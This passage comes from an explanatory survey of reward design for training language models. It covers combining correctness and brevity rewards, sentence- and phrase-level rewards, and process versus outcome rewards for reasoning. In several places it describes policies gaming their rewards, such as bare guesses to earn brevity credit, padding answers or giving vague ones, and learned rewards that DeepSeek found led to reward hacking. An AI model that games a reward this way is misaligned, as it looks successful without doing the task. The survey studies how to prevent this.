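| Li and colleagues' gated reward | 58.1% | 175 |

Nine tokens is enough for a bare guess. Giving brevity a small weight didn't help, partly because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and four are short, the short ones get an advantage of about 0.94 whether brevity is worth 1 point or 0.1. Using the lower of the correctness and brevity rewards also failed. Correct but long solutions then got no reward, so the easiest way to get any was an occasional lucky guess.

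The safe weight can also depend on the model. When the team rewarded negative final answers instead of short ones, the same 0.9 and 0.1 weights worked well for Qwen3-4B but led a smaller version to give negative answers almost every time.

The team's defence, Trust-Anchored Gating, makes one reward the anchor and pays the other only when the anchor is satisfied. With correctness as the anchor,

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ).

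With λ = 1, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. Apart from scale, this is the same as giving the length reward only to correct answers, which Liu and colleagues had already tried.

Li and colleagues introduce a way to choose the anchor. They train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, on the theory that large moves suggest a shortcut. This method picked correctness in all their tests. But a reward that the model already satisfies every time would hardly move the policy, so it could be chosen for the wrong reason. They concede that a small move doesn't guarantee agreement with the true reward.

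Gating also discards information, because all wrong answers score the same. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, propose a softer rule that works on advantages. If the primary and secondary advantages have the same sign, it adds them, with a weight α on the secondary one. If they conflict,

combined advantage = primary × (1 − tanh(α × |secondary| / |primary|)).

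The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the secondary advantage can shrink the primary one but never reverse its sign. For example, if a wrong answer has a primary advantage of −0.5 and a secondary advantage of 1.5, a plain sum gives 1, which makes that answer more likely. The new rule with α = 1 gives about −0.002. A later step recenters the combined advantages and can change a sign, but it never ranks an answer with a negative primary advantage above one with a positive primary advantage in the same group.

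This protection disappears when every answer in a group is wrong. The primary advantages are then all zero, so the update depends only on the secondary ones, which reward brevity. Even so, the team reports that its method achieved the best results on the primary goal among the methods it compared.

### Who chooses the trade-off

Using several reward values makes the weighting problem visible but doesn't remove it. Developers still have to choose weights, a limit, an order of priority or a mixture of policies, or let a gating layer infer the weights from annotators' overall choices.

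Separate scores can help people notice when the trade-off is wrong. In the math study, a team watching only the summed score would have seen rapid progress between steps 35 and 40. Separate questions also seem easier to answer. Safe RLHF's annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

The weights developers set may not match how much each score actually influences training. GRPO can cancel a small weight when every answer is wrong, and an easy reward can dominate a hard one at several weights. Developers therefore need to track each score during training and change the rule for combining them when an important score falls.

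## Rewards for parts of a long answer

A rule for combining scores sets how much each aspect counts, but every word of the response usually gets the same credit. For example, if an answer has ten sentences, each true half of the time, and the reward is the number of true sentences, the average reward is 5. An answer with seven true sentences scores above the average, so training makes all ten sentences more likely, including the three false ones. When only three sentences are true, training makes those three less likely along with the false ones.

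These mistakes average out over many samples. Answers in which the fourth sentence is true average 5.5, and answers in which it is false average 4.5. But chance variation in the other nine sentences typically shifts the total by about 1.5 points, so it takes about 36 answers for the one-point gap to reach twice its standard error. For 40-sentence answers, it takes about 156, whereas a single answer would be enough if each sentence had its own reward.

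PPO eases the problem with a value model, a second network that predicts the final reward from the text so far. If the prediction drops after a false sentence, that sentence gets less credit. But the value model learns from the same end-of-response rewards. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that its predictions are poor early in training, so each update moves the probabilities of most tokens in a response in the same direction. GRPO has no value model and gives every token in a response the same advantage.

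### When the reward arrives

The study that surveys cite for this problem is by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Their method lets several reward models score segments of different lengths, and each score arrives at the last token of its segment:

reward at token t = w₁ × s₁(t) + … + w_K × s_K(t) − β × log(policy's probability of the token / starting model's probability of it).

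Here s_k(t) is reward model k's score for the segment that ends at token t, or zero if none of its segments ends there. With one reward model and one segment covering the whole response, this is ordinary RLHF.

In the first test, GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The reward came from Perspective, a classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity before the sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward. The table shows the rewards for two made-up continuations.

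| | Toxicity at the start | After sentence 1 | After sentence 2 | After sentence 3 | Sum of sentence rewards | Whole-response reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.50 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.80 |

The whole-response reward is 0.95 higher than the sum in both rows, because the intermediate scores cancel. This constant doesn't affect which continuation is better, so the two rewards differ only in when they arrive. For continuation A, the sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.50 and 0.05, so nearly all the penalty falls on the second sentence.

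Training with one reward per sentence reduced toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while training with one reward per response reduced it to 0.130. Each figure is the toxicity of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over prompts. Sentence rewards also reduced fluency less. Perplexity, which is lower for more fluent text, rose from 9.58 to 9.77 with sentence rewards and to 11.75 with a single reward.

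This is fairly strong evidence that timing matters, with some limits. The team tuned each version separately and ended up with a KL penalty three times as strong for the single reward, and a stronger penalty tends to leave toxicity higher. But the sentence-level version was also more fluent, so its weaker penalty probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The continuations had at most 48 tokens, so the test didn't cover long answers. Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so the test shows that the sentence-level version optimized a given score better, but not whether people would find its text less toxic.

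Both policies learned from the same single-value reward model, and one received scores from it more often, so the test doesn't show a need for several kinds of score either.

### Three kinds of error in one answer

The second test by Wu and colleagues uses ambiguous factual questions, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when two people held the office. The policy, a version of Google's T5, reads relevant passages and writes a short explanatory answer. The dataset has 3,853 training questions, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The team used 1,000 training questions for the imitation stage, then had workers mark errors in the policy's answers to the remaining training questions.

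| Error type | Segment | Reward | Weight | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 0.3 | 83% |
| Wrong or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | Score learned from comparisons | 0.3 | 85% |

The workers often disagreed about where an error began and ended, so the team scored fixed segments instead of the marked passages. The workers' agreement about the segments was well above chance, which would produce about 50% agreement for relevance and 63% for missing information.

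The same workers also compared four answers to each question in all six pairings, and the team trained an ordinary single-value reward model on their choices for comparison. Both tasks took about six minutes per question, so the same labeling time produced either detailed labels for one answer or rough labels for four.

In a human evaluation of 200 test questions, the policy trained with three rewards made fewer factual errors and fewer relevance errors than the one trained with a single reward. The three-reward policy's answer was more complete for 19.5% of questions and less complete for 9.5%, with ties on the rest. When workers judged overall quality, they preferred the three-reward policy for 30.5% of questions (61) and the single-reward policy for 24.5% (49). If workers had no overall preference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance roughly a quarter of the time.

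The automatic results point the same way. The first two columns show the share of segments without an error, and higher is better throughout.

| Training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Single overall reward | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Three separate rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

However, these measurements come from the three reward models that trained the winning policy, so they favor it.

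The single reward was also a weak baseline. Its reward model predicted only 57.2% of held-out comparisons correctly, while the completeness model predicted 70.9% of its own. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that long answers are hard to judge as a whole, which is plausible. But a policy trained on such an inaccurate reward would probably do worse even if each sentence got exactly the right share of the credit.

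This second test changes both the segment length and the number of aspects, and no ablation separates the two changes. The team removed one reward model at a time, which showed that the policy learned from all three. Without the factual reward, for example, the share of sentences without a factual error fell from 82.5% to 64.0% on the development questions. One could separate the two changes by scoring the same three error types once per answer, or by giving each sentence a single overall score.

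### Changing only the length of the segment

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to such a test. It learns segment scores from ordinary preference pairs, with no extra labels. A new segment begins wherever the starting model is unsure of the next token, which tends to split the text into short phrases. The reward model scores each phrase, and training fits the average of these scores to people's choices with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

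The table compares policies with 3.8 billion parameters, trained with rewards for segments of different lengths. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

| Reward given for each | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 18.89 | 25.1 | 1,473 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
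| Sentence or clause | 25.56 | 32.8 | 2,626 |
| Phrase | 31.05 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.82 | 27.2 | 1,940 |

Phrase rewards did best, but finer rewards didn't consistently help. Sentence rewards made answers about a fifth longer than the whole-response reward did, and token rewards lowered the Arena-Hard score. A token is often only a fragment of a word, and its contribution depends on what comes after it.

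Yin and colleagues also used the phrase-level reward model to give a single reward at the end of each response. The AlpacaEval score was then 27.15, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. So the gain came from giving rewards throughout the response, not from the phrase-level model being better at scoring whole responses.

In the reverse experiment, an ordinary reward model scored each phrase. The policy got 14.39, below its score before training, and its answers shrank to 691 characters. This supports the earlier worry about using ordinary reward models to score unfinished answers. Perspective doesn't have that problem. The toxicity test also rewarded changes in the score. If Yin's team added up the raw scores in this experiment, as seems likely, that could have contributed to the poor result.

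The benefit of phrase rewards depended heavily on how the team rescaled them. The team's own method adjusts for a phrase's position in the response. With two simpler methods, or with no rescaling, AlpacaEval scores fell to between 17 and 20, far below the result for whole-response rewards. The rescaling method matters more than the choice between phrases and sentences, and this dependence makes the advantage of phrase rewards look rather fragile. Still, phrase rewards also beat whole-response and token rewards with two other starting models.

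### Dividing up an existing reward

Several methods from 2026 keep the ordinary reward model and divide its score after the response is complete. Chen and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Delete one word from a sentence, score the response again, and repeat this up to three times for each sentence.
2. Use the changes in the score to give every sentence a share of the reward, with a bargaining formula from game theory.
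3. Divide each sentence's share among its tokens with a small network that learns alongside the policy.

The result adjusts each token's advantage:

token advantage = response advantage × [(1 − λ) + λ × (token's share / average share)],

with limits on how far the last ratio can go. Suppose the response advantage is 1 and λ is 0.5. A token with twice the average share gets 1.5, and one with a fifth of the average gets 0.6. Shares are never negative, so a false sentence in a good answer still becomes more likely, only by less. The method softens the problem from the start of this section but can't reverse the push on a bad sentence.

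With a 9-billion-parameter policy, the new method's answers won 53.0% of comparisons against those from ordinary RLHF and lost 36.5%, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Dividing the reward among both sentences and tokens also beat dividing it only among sentences (54.5% to 35.4%) or only among tokens (48.6% to 41.6%).

The lead over SCAR was smaller, at 48.1% to 43.1%. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) describes SCAR, an earlier method that divides a reward among the parts of an answer according to their Shapley values. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution across every possible order of adding the parts.

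Chen's team argues that dividing a reward very finely can amplify its noise. In an illustrative run with a high learning rate, the rewards of SCAR and another token-level method fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while the new method stayed stable. This is only one run, but it fits the weak results for token rewards in the phrase experiment.

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, read token rewards off an existing model more cheaply. They define a token's influence as the change in the reward when a meaningless padding token takes its place. Testing every token this way would require a separate run for each, so they estimate all the influences at once from the reward's gradient. The method then raises or lowers each token's reward according to its share of the total influence:

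token reward = segment reward × (1 + 0.5 × token's share of influence).

They tested this on mathematical reasoning, where the segments are steps and a separate model scores each one. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 48.0% with a reward only for the final answer, 50.6% with step rewards added, and 53.8% with the step rewards divided among tokens.

It is less clear that better credit assignment explains the last gain. The shares ignore whether a token raised or lowered the reward, so in a bad step the method punishes an influential token equally whether it helped or hurt. A version that took the direction into account should assign credit better, but it reached only 52.6%. The adjustments are also tiny. In a step of 100 tokens, the average share is 1%, which changes the token's reward by 0.5%. A gain of 3.2 points from such small changes is surprising,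 unless a few tokens have most of the influence.

Neither method adds information about what people want. Chen and colleagues concede that dividing a reward can't correct a reward model that is wrong. The results of Wu, Tan and colleagues ranged from 50.0% to 53.8% depending on which step model supplied the scores.

### Sending each reward to its own tokens

When a response has several rewards, the same token can raise one and lower another. GDPO normalizes each reward separately but spreads the resulting advantages evenly over the response's tokens. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) keeps these advantages and changes only how they are distributed among the tokens.

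One of their tasks is to turn a question into a database query. Three programs check whether the response has the right format, whether the query runs and whether it returns the right result. To find the tokens that matter for the last check, the method runs the policy over its own response twice, once with the correct query in the prompt and once without it. The tokens whose predictions change most get the most credit or blame:

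token weight = (1 − β) + β × (change at this token / average change in the response).

The team set β to 0.5, so a token with four times the average change gets a weight of 2.5, and a token with no change gets 0.5. The weights average one, so the total credit for each reward stays the same.

In the earlier two-response example, the well-formatted wrong answer had GDPO advantages of about 0.7 for format and −0.7 for correctness, which cancelled out. Suppose a formatting tag in such an answer has a weight of 2.5 for format and 0.5 for correctness. Its combined advantage is 0.7 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 1.4. A wrong column name with these weights swapped gets −1.4. Training can then keep the format and change the column, which no weighting of whole-response scores could achieve. A cap limits these shifts in advantage when several rewards concentrate on the same tokens.

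The measured gains over GDPO are modest:

| Task and policy size | GDPO | Reward-specific credit |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 3 billion parameters | 67.32 | 68.60 |
| Database queries, 7 billion | 71.55 | 73.15 |
| Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench), 4 billion | 36.39 | 38.76 |
| Unfamiliar instructions (IFBench), 7 billion | 35.70 | 38.87 |

The IFBench results varied by about 1.5 to 2.6 points between training runs, so those gains are uncertain. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on another instruction benchmark fell from 55.33 to 53.50. On tool use, the final results were close, but the new method learned faster. After ten training steps, it produced the required format 97% of the time, versus 2% for GDPO.

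In an ablation on database queries, Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, and accuracy fell from 73.15% to 71.03%, slightly below GDPO. Using one shared set of weights for all three rewards gave 72.56%. This is good evidence that most of the gain came from finding the tokens that matter, and a smaller part from doing so separately for each reward.

This is the best evidence so far that keeping rewards separate can help with credit assignment, because a summed score would have lost the information about which part of the answer each reward belonged to. But the rewards came from programs with exact rules, not from human preferences. The method also needs text that explains each reward, such as a correct query or an instruction. It can't match a reward for length to particular parts of the answer, and a vague preference for one answer over another would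 provide little text for the prompt.

*RELATE* (2026) uses a simpler rule for advertising text. It assigns rewards that concern particular tokens to those tokens, and spreads rewards that depend on the whole text over all of it. This seems sensible for written answers too. A wrong date has a clear location, but a missing caveat doesn't, and two sentences may contradict each other even if each would be fine alone.

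### What finer rewards cost

Segment labels don't necessarily take longer to collect, as the six-minute tasks showed, but someone has to define the error types and segment lengths for each new task. Wu and colleagues also relied on careful workers, choosing 15 people after reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualification test. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that people's preferences between segments are hard to obtain and suggests rating each segment instead.

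The extra computation depends on the design. The three reward models for question answering added only about 1% to training time. In the toxicity test, each sentence needed its own call to Perspective. Chen and colleagues' method increased the time per training step by 81.5%, mostly because of repeated scoring, and SCAR increased it by 131.2%. Reward-specific credit added 10% to 20% compared with GDPO. Checking every claim in an answer against search results is slower still, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes existing methods for this as too slow to use during training.

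Finer rewards also give a policy more to exploit. If segment scores add up, a policy can earn more by writing more segments. With the weights that Wu's team used for question answering, a true sentence with two irrelevant clauses earns 0.5 − 2 × 0.3, or −0.1. If the relevance model wrongly labels both clauses relevant, the same sentence earns 1.1. The relevance model was right only 69.6% of the time. When the team removed the relevance reward, average answer length rose from 102 to 179, and the policy copied large parts of the passages.

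*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) gives each sentence of a model's reasoning +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. If these scores are summed, a policy could raise its total by adding obviously true sentences. Dividing by the number of sentences removes that incentive but creates one to give short, vague answers, which offer fewer chances to be wrong. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that policies can exploit factuality scores by giving less detail. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) therefore adds a reward for covering the information that a full answer should contain.

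Some teams go back to a single reward for this reason. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with one that scores individual claims and another that gives the whole answer a single yes-or-no reward, penalizing any factual inconsistency. It describes the yes-or-no reward as sparse but robust. Under that reward, a policy can't make up for one false claim with twenty safe ones, though it can still reduce its risk of a penalty by saying less.

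## Rewards for steps of reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, often over thousands of tokens. In mathematics and programming, a program can usually check the result, which makes the overall reward far more reliable than it is for ordinary prose. But it is still hard to tell from a single reward which steps contributed to the result, just as it is hard to tell which sentences earned the reward in prose. Researchers disagree about whether it is worth judging the steps as well.

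### One solution, scored two ways

Suppose a theater has 64 tickets and sells 48, and the question is what percentage is left. A model writes:

1. 64 − 48 = 16 tickets are left.
2. 16/64 = 1/4, because the sixes cancel.
3. 1/4 is 25%, so the answer is 25%.

The answer is right, but step 2 is nonsense. Crossing out matching digits isn't a valid way to simplify a fraction, and it works for 16/64 only by luck.

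An outcome reward depends only on the result. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, so this solution gets 1. A process reward scores each step, and would give the three steps in this solution 1, 0 and 1. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), which trains a small model on grade-school problems, uses the proportion of correct steps as the reward, which is 2/3 here.

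Now take a second solution that simplifies the fraction properly but then writes that 1/4 is 20%. Its outcome reward is 0, and its process reward is also 2/3. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* tests mixtures of the two:

reward = λ × process reward + (1 − λ) × outcome reward.

With λ = 0.5, the lucky solution gets 0.83 and the careless one 0.33. With λ = 0.9, they get 0.7 and 0.6.

Handbooks disagree about whether process rewards or outcome rewards are easier to exploit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists process rewards as harder to hack, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that badly specified ones are easier to hack. The answer probably depends on whether a program or a learned model does the checking. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a trustworthy program is hard to fool, whereas a process reward model is learned and has its own biases. An outcome reward from a learned model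 lacks the program's advantage.

### Choosing among finished solutions

The best-known evidence for process rewards comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to difficult math problems, and people labeled each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a valid but unhelpful step. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions had wrong answers but high scores from the current reward model, so they must have contained mistakes that the model had missed.

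The process reward model learned to predict these labels, and a solution's score was the product of its step probabilities. If the model gave the three ticket steps probabilities of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.9, the solution would score about 0.04. An outcome reward model learned to predict whether the final answer was right.

Each model then chose from up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The process model chose a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. The outcome model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the process model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest problems, the outcome model got slightly worse as the number grew, a mild case of overoptimization.

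The team also tested the models on recent exams, with 100 solutions per question.

| Exam | Process model | Outcome model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

These comparisons are confounded because the two models trained on different solutions. The outcome model trained on about ten times as many, drawn at random. Its labels also counted solutions as correct when they reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, as in the ticket example.

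Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process model replaced the human labelers. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- Process labels marked each step up to the first wrong one.
- Whole-solution labels recorded whether every step was right.
- Final-answer labels recorded whether the answer was right.

Process labels worked best with every amount of data, and whole-solution labels clearly beat final-answer labels because they catch solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The same model had judged the same steps for both the process labels and the whole-solution labels, so the further advantage of process labels comes from showing where the first error is. For a solution with ten steps, a right-or-wrong label carries at most 1 bit, while the position of the first error (or its absence)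 carries up to 3.5 bits.

These results are good evidence that step labels help a reward model choose among finished solutions, but they don't show what happens when a policy is trained against that reward model, which the team deliberately left out. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions shifts the distribution of solutions at most about 6.5 nats from the starting model's, and the model that writes the solutions is never trained on the reward model's scores. The process model did make errors that a policy could exploit. In one probability problem, it accepted a solution that counted five favorable outcomes instead of ten. Reinforcement learning would make such plausible mistakes more common.

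*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for questions that require a chain of searches, calculations and other tool calls. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from GPT-4o. When choosing from 30 attempts per question, the process model picked a correct one 42.65% of the time and the outcome model 23.89%. When the attempts came from a fine-tuned model, the process model reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the outcome model.

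That lead depends heavily on how the step scores are combined into one number. The 60.25% comes from scoring each attempt by its best step. Multiplying the step scores, which had worked well in mathematics, gave 23.06%, far below the outcome model's result. The team compared these rules on the benchmark itself, so the best figure may be somewhat too high.

Scoring an attempt by its best step makes some sense for agents, because a failed search does little harm if the next one succeeds. But an attempt with step scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.95 then gets 0.95, so the two bad steps don't lower its score. The highest score also tended to come late in the attempt, which suggests that the process model was partly scoring the outcome. Nath and colleagues didn't train a policy either.

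### How much data outcomes require

Outcome labels are usually much cheaper than step labels, but learning from them may require more data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under standard assumptions, the extra data needed grows at most polynomially with the number of steps, not exponentially.

The method takes finished attempts with a total reward for each, finds step rewards that add up to those totals, and trains on these step rewards as if someone had supplied them. The step rewards can be wrong even when their total is right, since an error of 1 too high on one step cancels an error of 1 too low on the next.

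A small example shows why this often does no harm. Suppose an attempt starts with move A or B and ends with move C or D. The data show totals of 6 for A then C, 4 for A then D, and 5 for B then C. These totals fit rewards of 3, 2, 3 and 1 for A, B, C and D, but they also fit 4, 3, 2 and 0. The individual rewards are uncertain, but the total for B then D, which nobody has tried, is 3 either way.

The theorem bounds the error in a policy's estimated reward, up to a constant, by

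H^1.5 × √(C × log(M/δ) / n).

H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts in the data, M the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the probability that the bound fails. C measures coverage, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step and how often that step appears in the data.

The theorem is useful because C concerns single steps rather than whole attempts. Suppose an attempt consists of ten choices, each between two moves, and the choices in the data were made at random. A new policy that always makes the same sequence of moves takes each move twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is 2. The same ratio for the whole sequence is 1,024.

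A polynomial factor can still mean a large increase in data. To keep the error bound fixed, n must grow in proportion to H³, so going from 10 steps to 20 multiplies the required data by eight, and going from 10 to 100 multiplies it by 1,000. These are upper limits, and the amount actually needed may be much lower, but the theorem doesn't rule out a very large practical advantage for step labels.

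The result also holds for Bradley-Terry comparisons of whole attempts, but the bound then has an extra factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. For totals between 0 and 2, that factor is about 109.

Besides coverage, the proof assumes that the data were collected in advance, that the true reward is among the candidates, and that a step's reward depends only on the current situation and the step. The last assumption fits language models poorly. If the situation is all the text so far, C after A and C after B are different steps, and the data no longer provide information about B followed by D. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that write token by token, coverage of steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. A reward model may treat similar partial solutions alike, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

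The proof also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. For the ticket solution, that sum would be 2 out of 3, showing that something is wrong. But a program that checks the answer gives the solution full marks. Because the theorem compares a sum with its parts rather than an answer check with judgments of whether each step is valid, it doesn't contradict the 2023 experiments.

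### Turning outcomes into step rewards

Jia and colleagues also prove that an advantage function can serve as a process reward. For a given policy, a step's advantage is the change it makes in the expected final reward. When the advantages are added up, the intermediate values cancel, as they do with the sentence rewards for toxicity. The sum is the final reward minus the expected reward at the start, so the best policy doesn't change.

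Using the expected reward itself as the step reward can favor a route with a lower maximum reward. Suppose a safe three-step route always earns 0.6, while a harder one earns 1 if the policy does everything right. The current policy usually fails on the harder route, averaging 0.1.

| Route | Expected reward after each step | Sum of expected rewards | Sum of advantages | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
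| Safe | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Hard, done right | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 1.2 | 0.65 | 1 |

The advantages are calculated for a policy that initially chooses each route half the time, which gives an expected reward of 0.35. Adding up the expected rewards favors the safe route because the sum counts a high early expected reward again at every step.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a related method, potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a partial-credit score and also leaves the best policy unchanged. The guide presents this as a theoretical basis for process reward models in general, but the guarantee covers only rewards based on changes in a score, not raw step scores that a system adds up.

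One can estimate an advantage by having the policy finish the solution many times from each point. With ten steps and 16 continuations per step, one solution takes 160 continuations.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) avoids those continuations. It trains a model to read a finished solution, reason about it in writing, label each of its steps as valid or invalid, and predict whether the final answer is right. The model gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, and nobody checks the step labels. The researchers hope that reasoning which finds real mistakes will lead to better predictions, so that training reinforces it.

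This worked well in mathematics. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 3,200 solutions and tested it on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step. Its F1 score rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored 78.3, and GPT-5.4-Instruct, without special training, scored 79.4. Written reasoning seemed essential, because another version of the Qwen3 model gained 13.9 points with it but only 0.7 when it gave labels alone.

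Better step judgments didn't help much with choosing solutions. When the first model picked the best of eight, its accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. Picking a correct solution whenever there was one would have given 78.1%. Two experts checked 60 of the other version's judgments and found that it had located the first error correctly in 47 cases and also explained it correctly in 38 of those.

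Fan and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. Measured in bits, the information that the written reasoning contains about the step labels is at least

uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong predictions − uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step labels are known.

If these terms are 1, 0.47 (for a 10% error rate) and 0.2, the reasoning contains at least 0.33 bits of information about the steps. With a 30% error rate, the middle term rises to 0.88 and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

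A positive bound is a weak guarantee, because even a model that writes only "this solution is wrong" provides information about the steps. At least one of them is probably invalid if the solution is wrong. The experiments, not the theorem, show that the model learned to locate errors.

The team names four conditions under which the method should fail:

- The model can predict the outcome without checking the steps.
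- Training doesn't make its predictions accurate.
- Valid steps don't reliably lead to success, or invalid ones to failure.
- The model is too weak to reason faithfully about each step.

Some of these failures appeared in the experiments. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, probably because it had found a shortcut. On agent tasks, three models improved by only 2.5 to 5.4 points on average. An agent can fail because it never ran a necessary search, in which case there may be no wrong step to find.

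A policy that learns from outcomes doesn't automatically become a good judge of steps. When the team trained one of the Qwen3 models to solve math problems, with a reward for right answers, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8. Training the same model to judge solutions raised the score to 77.7.

### How developers train reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how a leading reasoning model learned from outcomes. The first version, R1-Zero, used GRPO with 16 attempts per question. Rules or test programs checked each answer, and a second reward of equal weight depended on its format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any reward for individual steps.

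DeepSeek tried process reward models early on and gives three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates training.

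The third reason applies to any learned reward, and DeepSeek also avoided learned outcome rewards for reasoning tasks. The report acknowledges that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, which is what the 2023 study tested. It also says DeepSeek's failed attempts don't show that the approach can't work, and it gives no figures for them.

The final R1 model did use learned rewards for general requests. One reward model scored the helpfulness of the final summary alone, and another scored the safety of the whole response, including the reasoning. Each request belonged to one category or the other, so the two scores didn't conflict. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

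R1 considerably influenced other researchers, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. *Stop Summation* (2025) notes that Kimi K1.5, another 2025 reasoning model, also learned from checkable rewards for whole responses. The developers of the strongest closed models have published much less about their rewards, so we can't assume that those models were all trained this way.

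GRPO can't learn from outcomes when every attempt in a group fails, which is usual on very hard problems. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no success. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses step scores to rank the attempts in such groups. Because process models can give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions, the method also adjusts the step scores according to the outcome. *VeriGate* is also designed to add step scores while keeping the reliability of the answer check. In much recent work, process rewards supplement outcome rewards instead of replacing them.

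### When step rewards add information

A step reward that could be calculated from final outcomes, given enough attempts, adds no information about the goal. Advantages are rewards of this kind. They make learning faster, and may make it possible on very hard problems, but they don't change what counts as a good solution. In the ticket solution, the false cancellation leads straight to the right answer, so its advantage is zero or positive, even though a person would mark the step wrong.

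A person's label on the reasoning adds information because checking the final answer can't detect flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer. This matters if people will read and rely on the reasoning, or if the same flawed method would fail on the next problem. A single score for the whole solution can also reflect whether every step is valid, so several reward values aren't necessarily required. Separate scores for each step also show where the error is.

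Medicine is a clearer case than arithmetic, since a model can guess the right diagnosis while ignoring the test results. *FaithMed* (2026) therefore judges each step by what the model should be doing at that point, such as asking a good question, finding evidence, or appraising and applying it. But for both search agents and doctors' assistants, somebody has to decide what a good step looks like, which is the difficulty DeepSeek listed first. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add that nobody yet knows whether models trained on step labels in mathematics, where errors are fairly unambiguous, can also find errors in medicine or law.
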